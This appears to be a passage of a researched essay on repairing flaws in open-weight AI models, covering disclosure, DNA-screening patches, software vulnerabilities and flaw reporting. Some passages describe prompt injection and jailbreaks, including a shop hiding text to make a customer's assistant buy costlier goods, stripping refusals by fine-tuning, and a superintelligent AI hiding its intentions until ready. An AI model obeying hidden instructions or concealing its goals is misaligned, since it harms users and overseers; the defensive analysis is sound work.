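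If developers cannot rely on repairs after release, they have to settle more questions beforehand. Zingg and colleagues think developers should test a model on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for closed ones, whose developers can still restrict access or watch for abuse. Seger and colleagues go further and recommend that developers not release the weights of some highly capable models, at least at first. Their recommendation concerns models that could help someone cause extreme harm, and they think open release has brought large net benefits for most software and AI so far.

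### Amodei's answer to the open letter

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a short version of this case in a post Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter in favour of open weights. US officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied this, writing that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The post describes open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

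Amodei's greatest concern was that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Whether anyone publishes the weights makes no difference to that threat, and the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret. A lesser concern was the misuse of powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open-weight models could carry a higher risk of such misuse than closed ones, because it is very hard to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and developers cannot withdraw the weights. Stopping US businesses from using them would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be running legitimate American companies.

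Amodei instead proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and whether the model behaves as intended. They would have to be global to be effective, and Amodei thought even China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons. He also proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation costs much less than developing an equally good model independently.

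In the post, Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control, but disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that giving everyone a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely and gave biology as the main example, because developing and distributing a vaccine could take much longer than making a virus. The word "necessarily" is Amodei's, and the signatories had conceded that open weights carry distinct risks. The two sides still disagree about what to presume before anyone has tested a particular model. The signatories expected openness to help defenders, whereas Amodei wanted to settle the question by testing each model.

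Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this debate, as Nvidia and Hugging Face do on the other side. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would protect US companies from competition. Mandatory testing could also slow Anthropic's open-weight competitors, although it would apply to Anthropic's models too.

When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said that the capability behind it was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web noticed a tension between that response and Anthropic's position a month later. It argued that the same reasoning counts against restricting open-weight models, because restricting one kind of model only takes the capability away from people who follow the rules.

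This argument has some force, because releasing another model adds little if attackers can already get equally good help elsewhere. But the source of that help matters. GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI can still restrict access to it. The criticism would also work better against banning open weights, which Amodei opposed, than against testing every capable model before release.

### Where the comparison with software still holds

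Many flawed copies of software also stay in use after a fix is released. Heartbleed was still present on many machines years after the patch, and Seger and colleagues concede that people who build on open-source software usually fail to install patches, even when the licence requires it. Many do not know that their version is out of date, or find that the new one does not work with the rest of their system. The main victims may also be people other than the owners of the vulnerable machines. Heartbleed could expose the passwords of a website's visitors, who had no say in when the site's owner installed the patch.

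Open-source software may be no safer overall than closed software. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found no significant difference between the two in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. A comparison between models and software should therefore consider software as people actually maintain it, with fixes that often come late or not at all.

Among honest holders, then, software and models differ only in degree. Some people in both groups are careless, badly informed or worried that an update will break something, and better warnings or automatic updates could help both. The difference is larger with attackers. The researchers who emailed network operators about Heartbleed got more of them to patch, because the operators did not want to stay vulnerable. Someone using a model to break into computers wants to keep the dangerous capability, so a similar email would only tell them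 which version to keep.

These arguments come with qualifications. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded "tentatively" that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than in computer security. They did not claim that this was true of most AI research. Seger and colleagues also call their conclusion tentative, because the balance varies by model and use, and defences may improve. Zingg and colleagues base their conclusion on current tools and expect to revise it if researchers find a cheap and reliable way to patch models or verify their training.

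A discovery about an open model can also lead to a fix in a closed one. According to Zingg and colleagues, much of what researchers know about the vulnerabilities of language models comes from work on open-weight models, and researchers have applied the results to closed models. The developer of a closed model can then improve its safeguards for all its users at once. Scrutiny of an open model may therefore do more to fix its closed competitors than the copies that people have downloaded.

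Finally, the argument concerns dangerous capabilities, and models have many other kinds of flaws. Nobel and colleagues accept that the many-eyes argument holds "to some extent" for AI, because outside researchers can look for biased answers and accidental bad advice. If a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug, every clinic that uses it wants the error fixed. In the example with 100,000 copies, an update correcting that error that reached 90 per cent of honest holders would do about as much good as a software patch with the same reach, whatever the attackers did with their copies.

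Much of the material around a model is ordinary software. Seger and colleagues expect extra testers to help with self-contained bugs, such as a faulty login or a leak of user data, which developers can usually fix quickly. Researchers have also found malicious code in some of the scripts shared alongside models on sites such as Hugging Face. Zingg and colleagues think the many-eyes argument fully applies to this code.

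Even some attacks on the model itself give its holder a reason to update. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. A shop might hide text on a product page that makes a customer's AI assistant buy a more expensive item. The customer is the victim, and so wants a version of the model that ignores the hidden text. If researchers can produce one, the customer has much the same reason to switch to it as to update a vulnerable web browser.

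Jailbreaks are a mixed case. A clinic that offers patients a chatbot built on an open-weight model has a reason to install an update that blocks a jailbreak, because it doesn't want the chatbot to give patients dangerous instructions. An attacker who has downloaded the same model doesn't need the jailbreak, because fine-tuning can remove the model's refusals. Nobel and colleagues put the cost of dismantling such safeguards at under $200. The update would improve the clinic's service without making the attacker's copy any less dangerous.

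## The case for repairing what the capability attacks

A dangerous capability does harm only if it has a vulnerable target. Some people who accept that nobody can remove a capability from downloaded copies of a model therefore want to put more effort into protecting the targets. An outside defence reduces harm from a capability without changing the model, for example by patching software that the model could attack. If outside defences work, discovering a capability early is useful even when the model stays the same, because the people who protect the targets get time to prepare.

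### Adapting to a capability

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to serious harm into five steps. Suppose a developer creates a model that can write spear phishing emails, which are tailored to fool a particular person. Second, the model becomes available to a criminal. Third, the criminal uses it to write the emails and sends them. Fourth, an employee of an arms manufacturer falls for one, which lets the criminal into the company's files. Fifth, a foreign government buys the files and copies a weapon.

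Most proposals for managing advanced AI act on the first two steps, for example by training models to refuse requests or restricting who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for anything that acts on the later steps. In their example, the company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, to limit how many emails the criminal can send. It could train employees to recognise such emails and let only a few people open the most sensitive files. It could also keep false documents on its servers to make stolen files less useful. These measures work the same way whichever model the criminal used, and whether or not anyone can update that model.

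Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway. Bernardi and colleagues think AI policy needs more of this kind of preparation because controls on models will become harder to maintain as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls also limit beneficial uses, since removing virology knowledge from a model makes it less useful to students and vaccine researchers as well as to bioterrorists.

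For open-weight models, the main alternative to adaptation is to restrict release. Better outside defences would therefore let developers publish some models that would otherwise be too risky.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, work out possible responses, put some in place and measure whether they help. Testing matters because it can identify the risk, and the sooner someone finds a dangerous capability, the more time people have for the remaining steps. For example, two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattacks before AI that finds vulnerabilities became widespread.

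Adaptation can also be very slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They recommend adaptation alongside controls on models and do not claim that any particular defence on their list would work.

### Telling defenders first

An early discovery gives defenders more time only if someone tells them about it. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) proposed a reporting system based loosely on how security researchers report software vulnerabilities. A finder, such as the developer or an outside tester, would report evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator, ideally an office in the US government. The coordinator would judge how serious the capability was and pass the report to defenders, such as government agencies, other AI companies or firms that make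 DNA to order, before the public learned of it.

Unlike maintainers of faulty software, many of these defenders could not change the model, but they would be responsible for something it could attack.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the system with an imaginary case. Partway through training a model, a developer discovers that it has become much better at breaking into the computers that run critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the result, while the developer tightens its security to keep the model from being stolen. Over the following months, government agencies use the model to find infrastructure vulnerabilities so that they can be patched. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

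The plan works only if attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. O'Brien and colleagues list the premature release of weights among the ways attackers might get one. In their scenario, the developer discovers the capability before release, so both protections are in place. Once the weights are public, the only protection left is that attackers do not know about the capability, and a tester who posts the discovery online removes that too. This is a problem for the many-eyes argument. O'Brien and colleagues also note that giving more outside researchers access makes it more likely that someone finds a problem, but increases the number of people who could reveal it. They suggest rewarding researchers who report privately.

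Reporting also faced practical obstacles in 2024. Companies feared that officials would leak their secrets. A researcher might break the law by confirming that a model could do something illegal, and it was unclear which office should receive voluntary reports. A 2023 executive order already required some developers to report test results to the government, and O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to create a more durable system. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

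Companies have since put parts of the idea into practice. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find vulnerabilities and report them to software maintainers, resembles the imaginary case. In biology, the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) was still trying in late 2025 to set up channels for AI developers to warn defenders before publishing a discovery. By then, a group that included IBBIS had completed one such disclosure without a permanent system.

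### The test of DNA screening

A protein is a chain of molecules called amino acids. Their order determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists who design a new protein usually order DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. These companies check who the customer is and screen each order with software that looks for similarities to the sequences of known toxins and viruses.

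AI tools for protein design can produce a protein with a different sequence but a similar predicted shape. In autumn 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested whether freely available design tools could disguise a dangerous protein from the screening software that DNA companies use. They generated thousands of altered versions of the poison ricin on a computer and asked two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to run them through their software, which missed them.

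Horvitz and Wittmann told a few trusted contacts about the discovery, including officials at the White House science office. One official called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, the security term for a vulnerability that defenders do not yet know about. Horvitz asked Microsoft's security staff how they handle such cases. The growing team organised itself like the emergency response groups that deal with serious software vulnerabilities.

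The team had to decide whom they could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. Telling such a person gives away very little, because they could soon get the same results themselves.

In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that makers of the major screening systems had a first patch within one or two weeks. But a patch that catches altered ricin might miss other altered proteins, so the team built a much larger test. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested four screening tools on about 76,000 altered versions of 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins and ten came from viruses, and published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design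 tools*.

The unpatched tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins, but results on the altered versions varied widely. One tool missed more than 75 per cent of the potential toxins, according to *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, the news report that *Science* published with the paper. The makers of three of the four tools then patched them. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint that the team released in December 2024, reports that after the patches, the average detection rate was 97 per cent for the altered proteins that computer models rated most likely to keep working.

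Nobody made any of these proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been harmful. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that laboratory work would be an important check but that international treaties on biological weapons might rule it out (Michigan Public, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, 2025). A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins instead, suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and evades the patched software.

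The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the DNA companies' trade body, told its members about the problem in about July 2024, when the patches were ready. Microsoft said the team had worked discreetly for ten months. Wittmann said the team spent longer, between a year and a half and nearly two years, on what to publish and how. Some experts wanted full disclosure so that others could build defences, and some thought the team should never publish such information. The journal's reviewers asked for details that the team had left out.

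They decided to publish the paper but restrict the most sensitive data and code. For each item, they asked how much it would help someone who could already get the same design tools. IBBIS now reviews requests for the restricted material, which it has sorted into tiers by risk. Applicants normally need to belong to a recognised institution and have a good reason, and IBBIS explains its decision to anyone it turns down. The published paper contains much more than the preprint did. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that biologists found its argument more convincing than earlier warnings because it came with data.

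The team changed the screening software but not the design tools, which anyone can still download and use to alter a protein. Wittmann thinks defences in this field should mostly work this way, because the skills that help someone design a medicine also help someone design a toxin.

### Why this repair was possible

The team knew which software to repair, an advantage that defenders of computer networks often lack. A protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, and most people who want to make one have to order the DNA. Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls synthetic DNA the most useful chokepoint for preventing biological attacks, partly because only a few companies and countries can supply the more complex kinds.

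They could also reach the people who ran it. Horvitz and Wittmann contacted the heads of the first two DNA companies directly, and the consortium put them in touch with more than 40 companies and organisations. The researchers who sent out warnings about Heartbleed had no such central contact. Horvitz's position at Microsoft probably helped too. An unknown researcher with the same discovery might have struggled to get a chief executive's attention, which is one argument for the permanent coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed.

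The repair was an ordinary software update, and the DNA companies wanted it. Horvitz compared the process he hopes for to Windows Update, with patches arriving regularly in the background. The master-key weakness that Matt Blaze discovered could not be fixed with an update like this.

Finally, the people who could fix the problem heard about it before the public did. The design tools were already freely available, so only secrecy kept the method from attackers while the patches were incomplete. The secrecy lasted long enough, but someone else could have made the same discovery in the meantime, as happened with Heartbleed. It also helped that people rarely try to order dangerous DNA. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told NPR that his company had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years.

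When these conditions are missing, a discovery may lead only to a warning. A few years earlier, another team had used an AI tool to design 40,000 molecules that might act like nerve agents in less than six hours. They kept the chemical structures secret and warned publicly that this was possible, but they had no fix to offer.

Even for DNA, a patch protects people only if the company that receives an order runs the software. The Institute for Progress estimates that about 80 per cent of commercial suppliers would need to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. Screening could then deter attackers who did not know which companies to avoid. The United States has mainly used government research money to get companies to screen, and the Belfer Center at Harvard notes that the rules do not cover the whole private market. Nikki Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) describes the first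 serious bipartisan bill to make screening mandatory.

The patches will also become less effective over time. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of the same four tools. Two did well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. But all of these tools rely on some resemblance to a known threat, so a much better design tool could defeat them. Software that predicts what a protein does, whatever its sequence, would be a stronger defence, but none is ready for use. Diggans would like the whole exercise repeated every six months. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, is more pessimistic. In *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* (2025), he predicted that AI's ability to create something deadly would advance faster than its ability to detect the components.

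### Waiting for the first harm

The DNA team repaired their target before anyone was known to have attacked it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that governments will often act so early, but he thinks they will usually act in time. He argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) that the public resists paying to prepare for a disaster, then reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, after the first small one. He therefore thinks campaigners should save their limited political influence for dangers that would give no such warning, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, because a clever enough system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

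Alexander thinks criminal hacking with open-weight models is different. It might cause billions of dollars in damage, and governments would then ban open weights, unless defenders using similar models had prevented the worst of it. He applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. Most bioterrorists fail, and the median number of deaths in the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An attacker who would have killed one person with anthrax might then kill two, and he expects that to be enough for a government crackdown.

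He raises the strongest objection himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be no attack to serve as a warning between the point where AI helps a little and the point where it helps enormously. If attempts happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). So if there is one serious attempt every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from slightly useful to extremely dangerous, the chance that the year passes without an attempt is about 61 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Diggans's evidence that attempts are very rare supports the objection. Diggans finds this rarity reassuring, and in the short run it is, but it also means that the first serious attempt might come only after AI has become extremely dangerous.

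Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. In the example, doubling the rate of attempts lowers the chance of no warning to about 37 per cent, which is still too high to be safe. An attempt also serves as a warning only if it attracts attention and people learn that AI was involved, and a failed attack that kills nobody may not meet either condition.

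He also expects hacking alone to alarm governments enough to make them act. That seems plausible for a ban on open weights, since a ban would also cover models that help with biology. It could stop the release of more capable models, but people would still have the ones they had already downloaded. Hacking would do less to improve outside defences against biological attacks, because it would push companies to patch their computers but give nobody a particular reason to improve DNA screening.

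## Who holds the flawed copy and whether they want it fixed

Holders' incentive to update depends on the flaw. Nobody wants a model that produces gibberish, so almost every holder will install a fix. But some people downloaded an image generator because it can make illegal pictures, and they will keep it as it is. Most flaws fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Errors that make a model work badly

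Google released Gemma, a family of small open-weight models, in February 2024. Running a model requires a program that loads its weights and carries out its calculations. Programmers had written several such programs for Gemma, including versions for the code libraries Keras, PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers. Two weeks after the release, Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024) listed eight errors in these programs and in Google's documentation. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, was then two brothers, Daniel and Michael Han, with no revenue or funding. They had started looking because of discrepancies in the loss, the measure of a model's errors during training.

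Several of the errors came from rounding. A program numbers each piece of text to mark its place in the sequence. The Keras version stored these numbers in a format with too few digits, which turned both 8190 and 8191 into 8192, so neighbouring pieces of a long text could get the same position. The brothers identified the error by comparing the Keras version with Google DeepMind's own code, which used whole numbers. They also found a misprint in Google's technical report, in the marker that ends a speaker's turn. When they tested both markers with a knock-knock joke, the model answered "Gemma who?" with the right one and "Gemma what?" with the misprinted one.

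The fixes spread through the libraries. Version 4.38.2 of Transformers included one, so people who updated the library got it without downloading the weights again. In a Hugging Face thread titled *Dont download, google scuttled this model*, a user reposted a message from Unsloth's developer saying that the fixes should by then have reached Transformers, Keras, PyTorch Gemma and vLLM, another program for running models.

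Open scrutiny worked here much as Raymond described in his many-eyes argument. Outsiders noticed a problem, found the faulty lines and sent corrections to maintainers who wanted them. But the errors were all in code and documentation, which people can read, and Gemma's weights did not change.

Two years later, Unsloth found similar errors in the programs that run Gemma 4. Its *Gemma 4 Fine-tuning Guide* describes one that affected the two smallest versions of the model. To save work, the later layers of these models reuse results that earlier layers have stored in a temporary cache. People usually switch the cache off for fine-tuning, and the later layers then calculated the missing results from the wrong inputs. When asked for one plus one, the model answered correctly with the cache on but produced a string of unrelated fragments with it off. After Unsloth's fix, the two settings gave identical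 results.

Another error crashed the two largest versions at the first question. The program was meant to remove a set number of entries from the end of a list of layers. For these models that number was zero, which made the Python instruction it used remove the whole list.

This time the fixes reached some users before others. Unsloth said in the notes to its *v0.1.36 beta* that the errors affected every package and that Gemma 4 training "now works properly only in Unsloth". Unsloth gains users if people believe this. But the public issue tracker for Transformers also had a report of the cache error, so that library's maintainers could see it. People who used other packages wanted the same fixes and had to wait for their own maintainers to add them.

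### Vulnerabilities in the software that runs models

The programs that run models also have vulnerabilities, and some closely resemble those in older software. In May 2026 the security firm Cyera disclosed a vulnerability in Ollama, a popular open-source program for running models on one's own computer. The flaw works much like Heartbleed. According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an attacker could upload a model file that greatly overstated the size of a block of weights. Ollama did not check the stated size, so it read past the end of the data and copied adjacent memory into a new model file. The attacker could then use Ollama's sharing feature to send that file to another server.

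The attack took three requests and no password. The stolen memory might include users' conversations, customer data or the keys to other services. The patch compares the stated size with the real one, as the OpenSSL patch did. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) lists every version before 0.17.1 as vulnerable. Cyera also told owners to replace any keys that might have leaked.

As with Heartbleed, owners have good reason to install the patch. They also have good reason to patch most other vulnerabilities in such software, and outside researchers now find a lot of them. Underhill (2026) reported in *DEF CON 34* that researchers had presented ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp at that year's DEF CON security conference. Llama.cpp is the open-source program that does the calculations inside Ollama and many similar tools.

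A later case in llama.cpp shows coordinated disclosure working as intended. One of its components lets several computers share the work of running a model. Min P. Hong, a researcher at the security firm SEWORKS, found that a request to copy an empty block of data made the component skip a safety check, which could let an attacker run code on the machine. The maintainers released a fix on 24 November 2026, and the security firm VulnCheck published the vulnerability two days later. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reported no known attacks. But the vulnerability was the third critical one in that component in about five weeks. The project had already called the component "fragile and insecure" in its documentation and warned people not to run it on an open network.

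Repairs can also be incomplete. Companies use vLLM to serve a model to many people at once. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how an invalid image made vLLM return an error message that revealed a location in the server's memory. This reduced the possible locations an attacker had to guess from about four billion to about eight. Combined with a second vulnerability in software that decodes images, the leak could let the attacker take control of the server. Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixed the error message.

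Version 0.14.1 had another vulnerability, though. Users of vLLM can forbid it to run code that comes with a downloaded model, but two files always allowed it, so a malicious model could run its code whatever the user had chosen. *CVE-2026-4944* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, traces this to two earlier fixes that had missed those files. People who updated promptly were still vulnerable, but because anyone could read the code, someone could find the problem and report exactly which files to change.

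Sometimes the public learns of a vulnerability before a fix exists. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (October 2026) reported one in LMCache, a program that speeds up models by storing intermediate results. The flaw affected only servers that other machines could reach over a network, so owners could protect themselves by blocking that access.

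### Owners who do not update

Even owners who would benefit from a patch often fail to install it. In February 2026, LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* reported 12,269 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could use without a password. About 1,000 of them, or 8 per cent, still had a vulnerability from 2024 that gives an attacker full control of the program and often of the machine it runs on. Malware Patrol's *Over 14000 Ollama Instances Exposed to the Internet* found that only about 7 per cent of 4,400 sampled servers were running the latest stable version.

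The owners of these servers are probably less careful than average, since leaving Ollama open to the internet is itself a mistake. But a measure that covers more kinds of user also suggests that people are slow to update. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) looked at downloads of Keras after the release of version 3.9.0, which contained critical security patches. People were still downloading versions from 2023 far more often than most of the newer ones. The researchers describe this as a sign of inertia, not rigorous proof.

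It is hard to know how many Ollama servers remain vulnerable to the Heartbleed-like attack. Cyera counted about 300,000 servers reachable over the internet, but that count includes servers whose owners had already installed the patch.

Ollama's maintainers did not want a fix that an outsider had written. The program has no password check of its own. Users began asking for one in October 2023, and in September 2024 a contributor submitted working code. Ollama's founder declined it and suggested that people put a separate program in front of Ollama to check who is connecting. LeakIX calls this negligence because most people who install Ollama are not network specialists and will not set up a second program. The maintainers think Ollama should run models and that other projects can add the rest. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting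 opens it to other computers.

The makers of the databases Redis and MongoDB once took a similar position. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and MongoDB eventually changed its default settings. Anyone can add a password check to their own copy of Ollama because the code is open, but the owners of the 12,269 servers had not done so. Although openness had produced both the warning and the code, most of these owners needed the maintainers to make a password check the default.

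### Flaws that no patch removes cleanly

Some flaws in the model itself also hurt the person who runs it. A company that uses a model to write software wants that code to be secure. But the model learned to program from public code, some of it insecure, and there is no line in the weights that the company can correct. Whether a piece of code is safe may also depend on the rest of the program. For example, a function that looks up a patient's record may be harmless if another part of the program has already checked who is asking, but a serious leak if nothing has.

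Developers can train the next model on more examples of secure code, which should make mistakes rarer but cannot rule them out. Meanwhile, the company can run a vulnerability scanner on the model's output or have a programmer review it. This is a workaround, since the model will keep making the same mistakes and the company has to catch them each time.

Prompt injection (hidden instructions in a document or web page) is hard to fix for a different reason. A model receives the user's request and the document as one sequence of text. OpenSSL's programmers could stop Heartbleed by comparing two numbers, but there is no equally definite test for which sentences are the user's commands. An email that ends "please forward this to the finance team" might be an ordinary message to summarise, a request the assistant should act on, or an attack.

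The damage depends largely on what else the model can do. A hidden instruction might make a model that can only write summaries produce a false one, but if the model can also read a company's files, a similar instruction might make it reveal them. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. More than 48 per cent offered models that can use tools, for example to run code or read files, and 22 per cent could process images, in which an attacker can also hide instructions.

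The owner of an AI assistant can limit the harm from hidden instructions by changing the software around the model. For example, the software might require a person's approval before the assistant spends money, or block its access to confidential files while it reads web pages. These restrictions make the assistant less useful, so owners do not switch off every tool. Training can also make a model less likely to obey hidden instructions, but the owner benefits only by moving to a new version.

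Zingg and colleagues think someone has to keep testing a model for as long as people use it, because even clean training data does not guarantee safe output. Testing by outsiders helps with both kinds of flaw. Owners can guard against each problem that testers find, but developers can train against it only if they hear about it.

### Telling developers about a flaw

People who find flaws in AI models often don't know where to report them, whereas software security researchers usually do. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 AI flaw-reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It concluded that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" that for software.

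Each of the 12 reporting systems asks for different information. The form from MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53 fields, while one of OpenAI's has seven. Only three systems accept anonymous reports. Many of the researchers interviewed did not know that these systems existed or which one applied to a given flaw, and some people post jailbreaks on social media instead.

A report to one developer may also do nothing for users of other models. The same jailbreak or hidden instruction can work on several companies' models, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Someone who wants to alert every affected developer has to fill in a separate form for each. In software, one group maintains a shared library, and its patch can fix a vulnerability for every product that uses the library. Models from different developers may share a weakness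 without sharing any component that one group could patch.

A 2025 paper led by Longpre described AI flaw reporting as fragmented and proposed defining a flaw broadly, as any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that the later paper introduces, adopts this definition. People can therefore report a biased answer as well as a security hole, without first working out the right category.

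On the form, the finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear, and only six fields are compulsory. The system then produces a standard machine-readable report, which the finder can keep or send to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. The system keeps no copy unless the finder chooses to send one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face helped design the system, and several of the contributing organisations have promised to connect their own systems to it.

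Longpre and colleagues have tested early versions of their reporting system with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws, but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. They acknowledge that a collection of reports about unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers. The system sends reports to developers and registries, so people who hold downloaded copies of open-weight models may never see them. The paper does not cover flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning, which it leaves for later work.

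### How long people keep old models

If a developer responds to a report by publishing a better model, the fix reaches holders of the old one only if they switch. Projects that build on open models rarely do. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 310 open-source software projects on GitHub from when each began using an open model. It compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases and recorded whether the project had changed its models or its ordinary code libraries.

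| | Models | Code libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of releases with a change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Changes that added something | 88.6% | 37.7% |
| Changes that removed something | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Changes that replaced one thing with another | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Changes that updated a version | not counted separately | 38.9% |

When projects did change their models, they usually added one and kept the ones they had. Only 44 of the 1,426 recorded changes replaced one model with another. The typical project whose collection grew ended with twice as many models as it started with. The model developers added most often was a version of BERT, which Google released in 2018.

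These figures cover all changes of model, and most had nothing to do with safety. Developers most often said they changed models because they wanted the software to do something new. Many of the models are also small and built for narrow tasks such as sorting text, so a project may have little reason to replace one that still works. Even so, developers on these projects are used to installing library updates but rarely replace their models, so a safety fix that arrives only as a new model is likely to spread slowly among them.

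The Ollama servers also held many older models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the three most common families whichever way SentinelLABS counted, although Google had released Gemma 3 in March 2025, near the start of the scans. The average number of models per server rose from three to four during the year. Old models may sit unused, so these counts show which models people have kept, not how often they use them.

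People who pay for hosted models switch models much faster. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing one line of text. A leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and after a year only about 4 per cent of that early share is left. Its share of use halves in nine weeks for programming and in seven months for role-play, but does not decline for translation.

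An old model can lose market share while people keep using it, because the market grew about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year. Among leading models still on sale a year later, the median one earned only 8 per cent less than before. Since prices rarely changed, people were probably using it almost as much as before, while new use went to newer models. The developer of a closed model can end this use by switching the old version off. Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically do so after sixteen months, whereas open-weight models have no shutdown date.

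Some people have good reasons to want an old copy. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) identified 1,348 scientific papers that used closed models from major providers, where every such model has since been shut down. Nobody can now repeat those experiments through the providers' official services. With an open-weight model, a researcher can check a result years later on exactly the same weights, flaws included. Replacing the old version with an update would be a loss to that researcher, and keeping it harms nobody.

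### The images behind Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open-weight image generator from October 2022. Its developers trained it on part of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image links with captions that the German non-profit LAION had published for researchers. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse material.

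Possessing such images is a crime, so Thiel could not download the dataset and look through it. He compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material and used software to find similar images. He identified more than 3,200 suspected images, and outside organisations, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, confirmed about 1,000 of them. The dataset had been public for more than a year and a half. Thiel could find the images because LAION had published its data, which most developers of image generators do not do.

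LAION withdrew the dataset that month. With help from child-protection organisations, it removed 2,236 links and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It also gave people with older copies a way to identify the entries to delete. Almost all of them were researchers who did not want illegal material on their computers, so they shared the public's interest in removing it. The discovery led to a fix, but LAION could not make anyone apply it to an old copy.

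Cleaning the list did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. Thiel thought the illegal images had probably influenced Stable Diffusion 1.5. He also thought the model could combine what it had learned about children with what it had learned about adult pornography. Even a model trained without the illegal images might therefore be able to produce new ones. He recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 where possible, unless someone had added safety measures to them.

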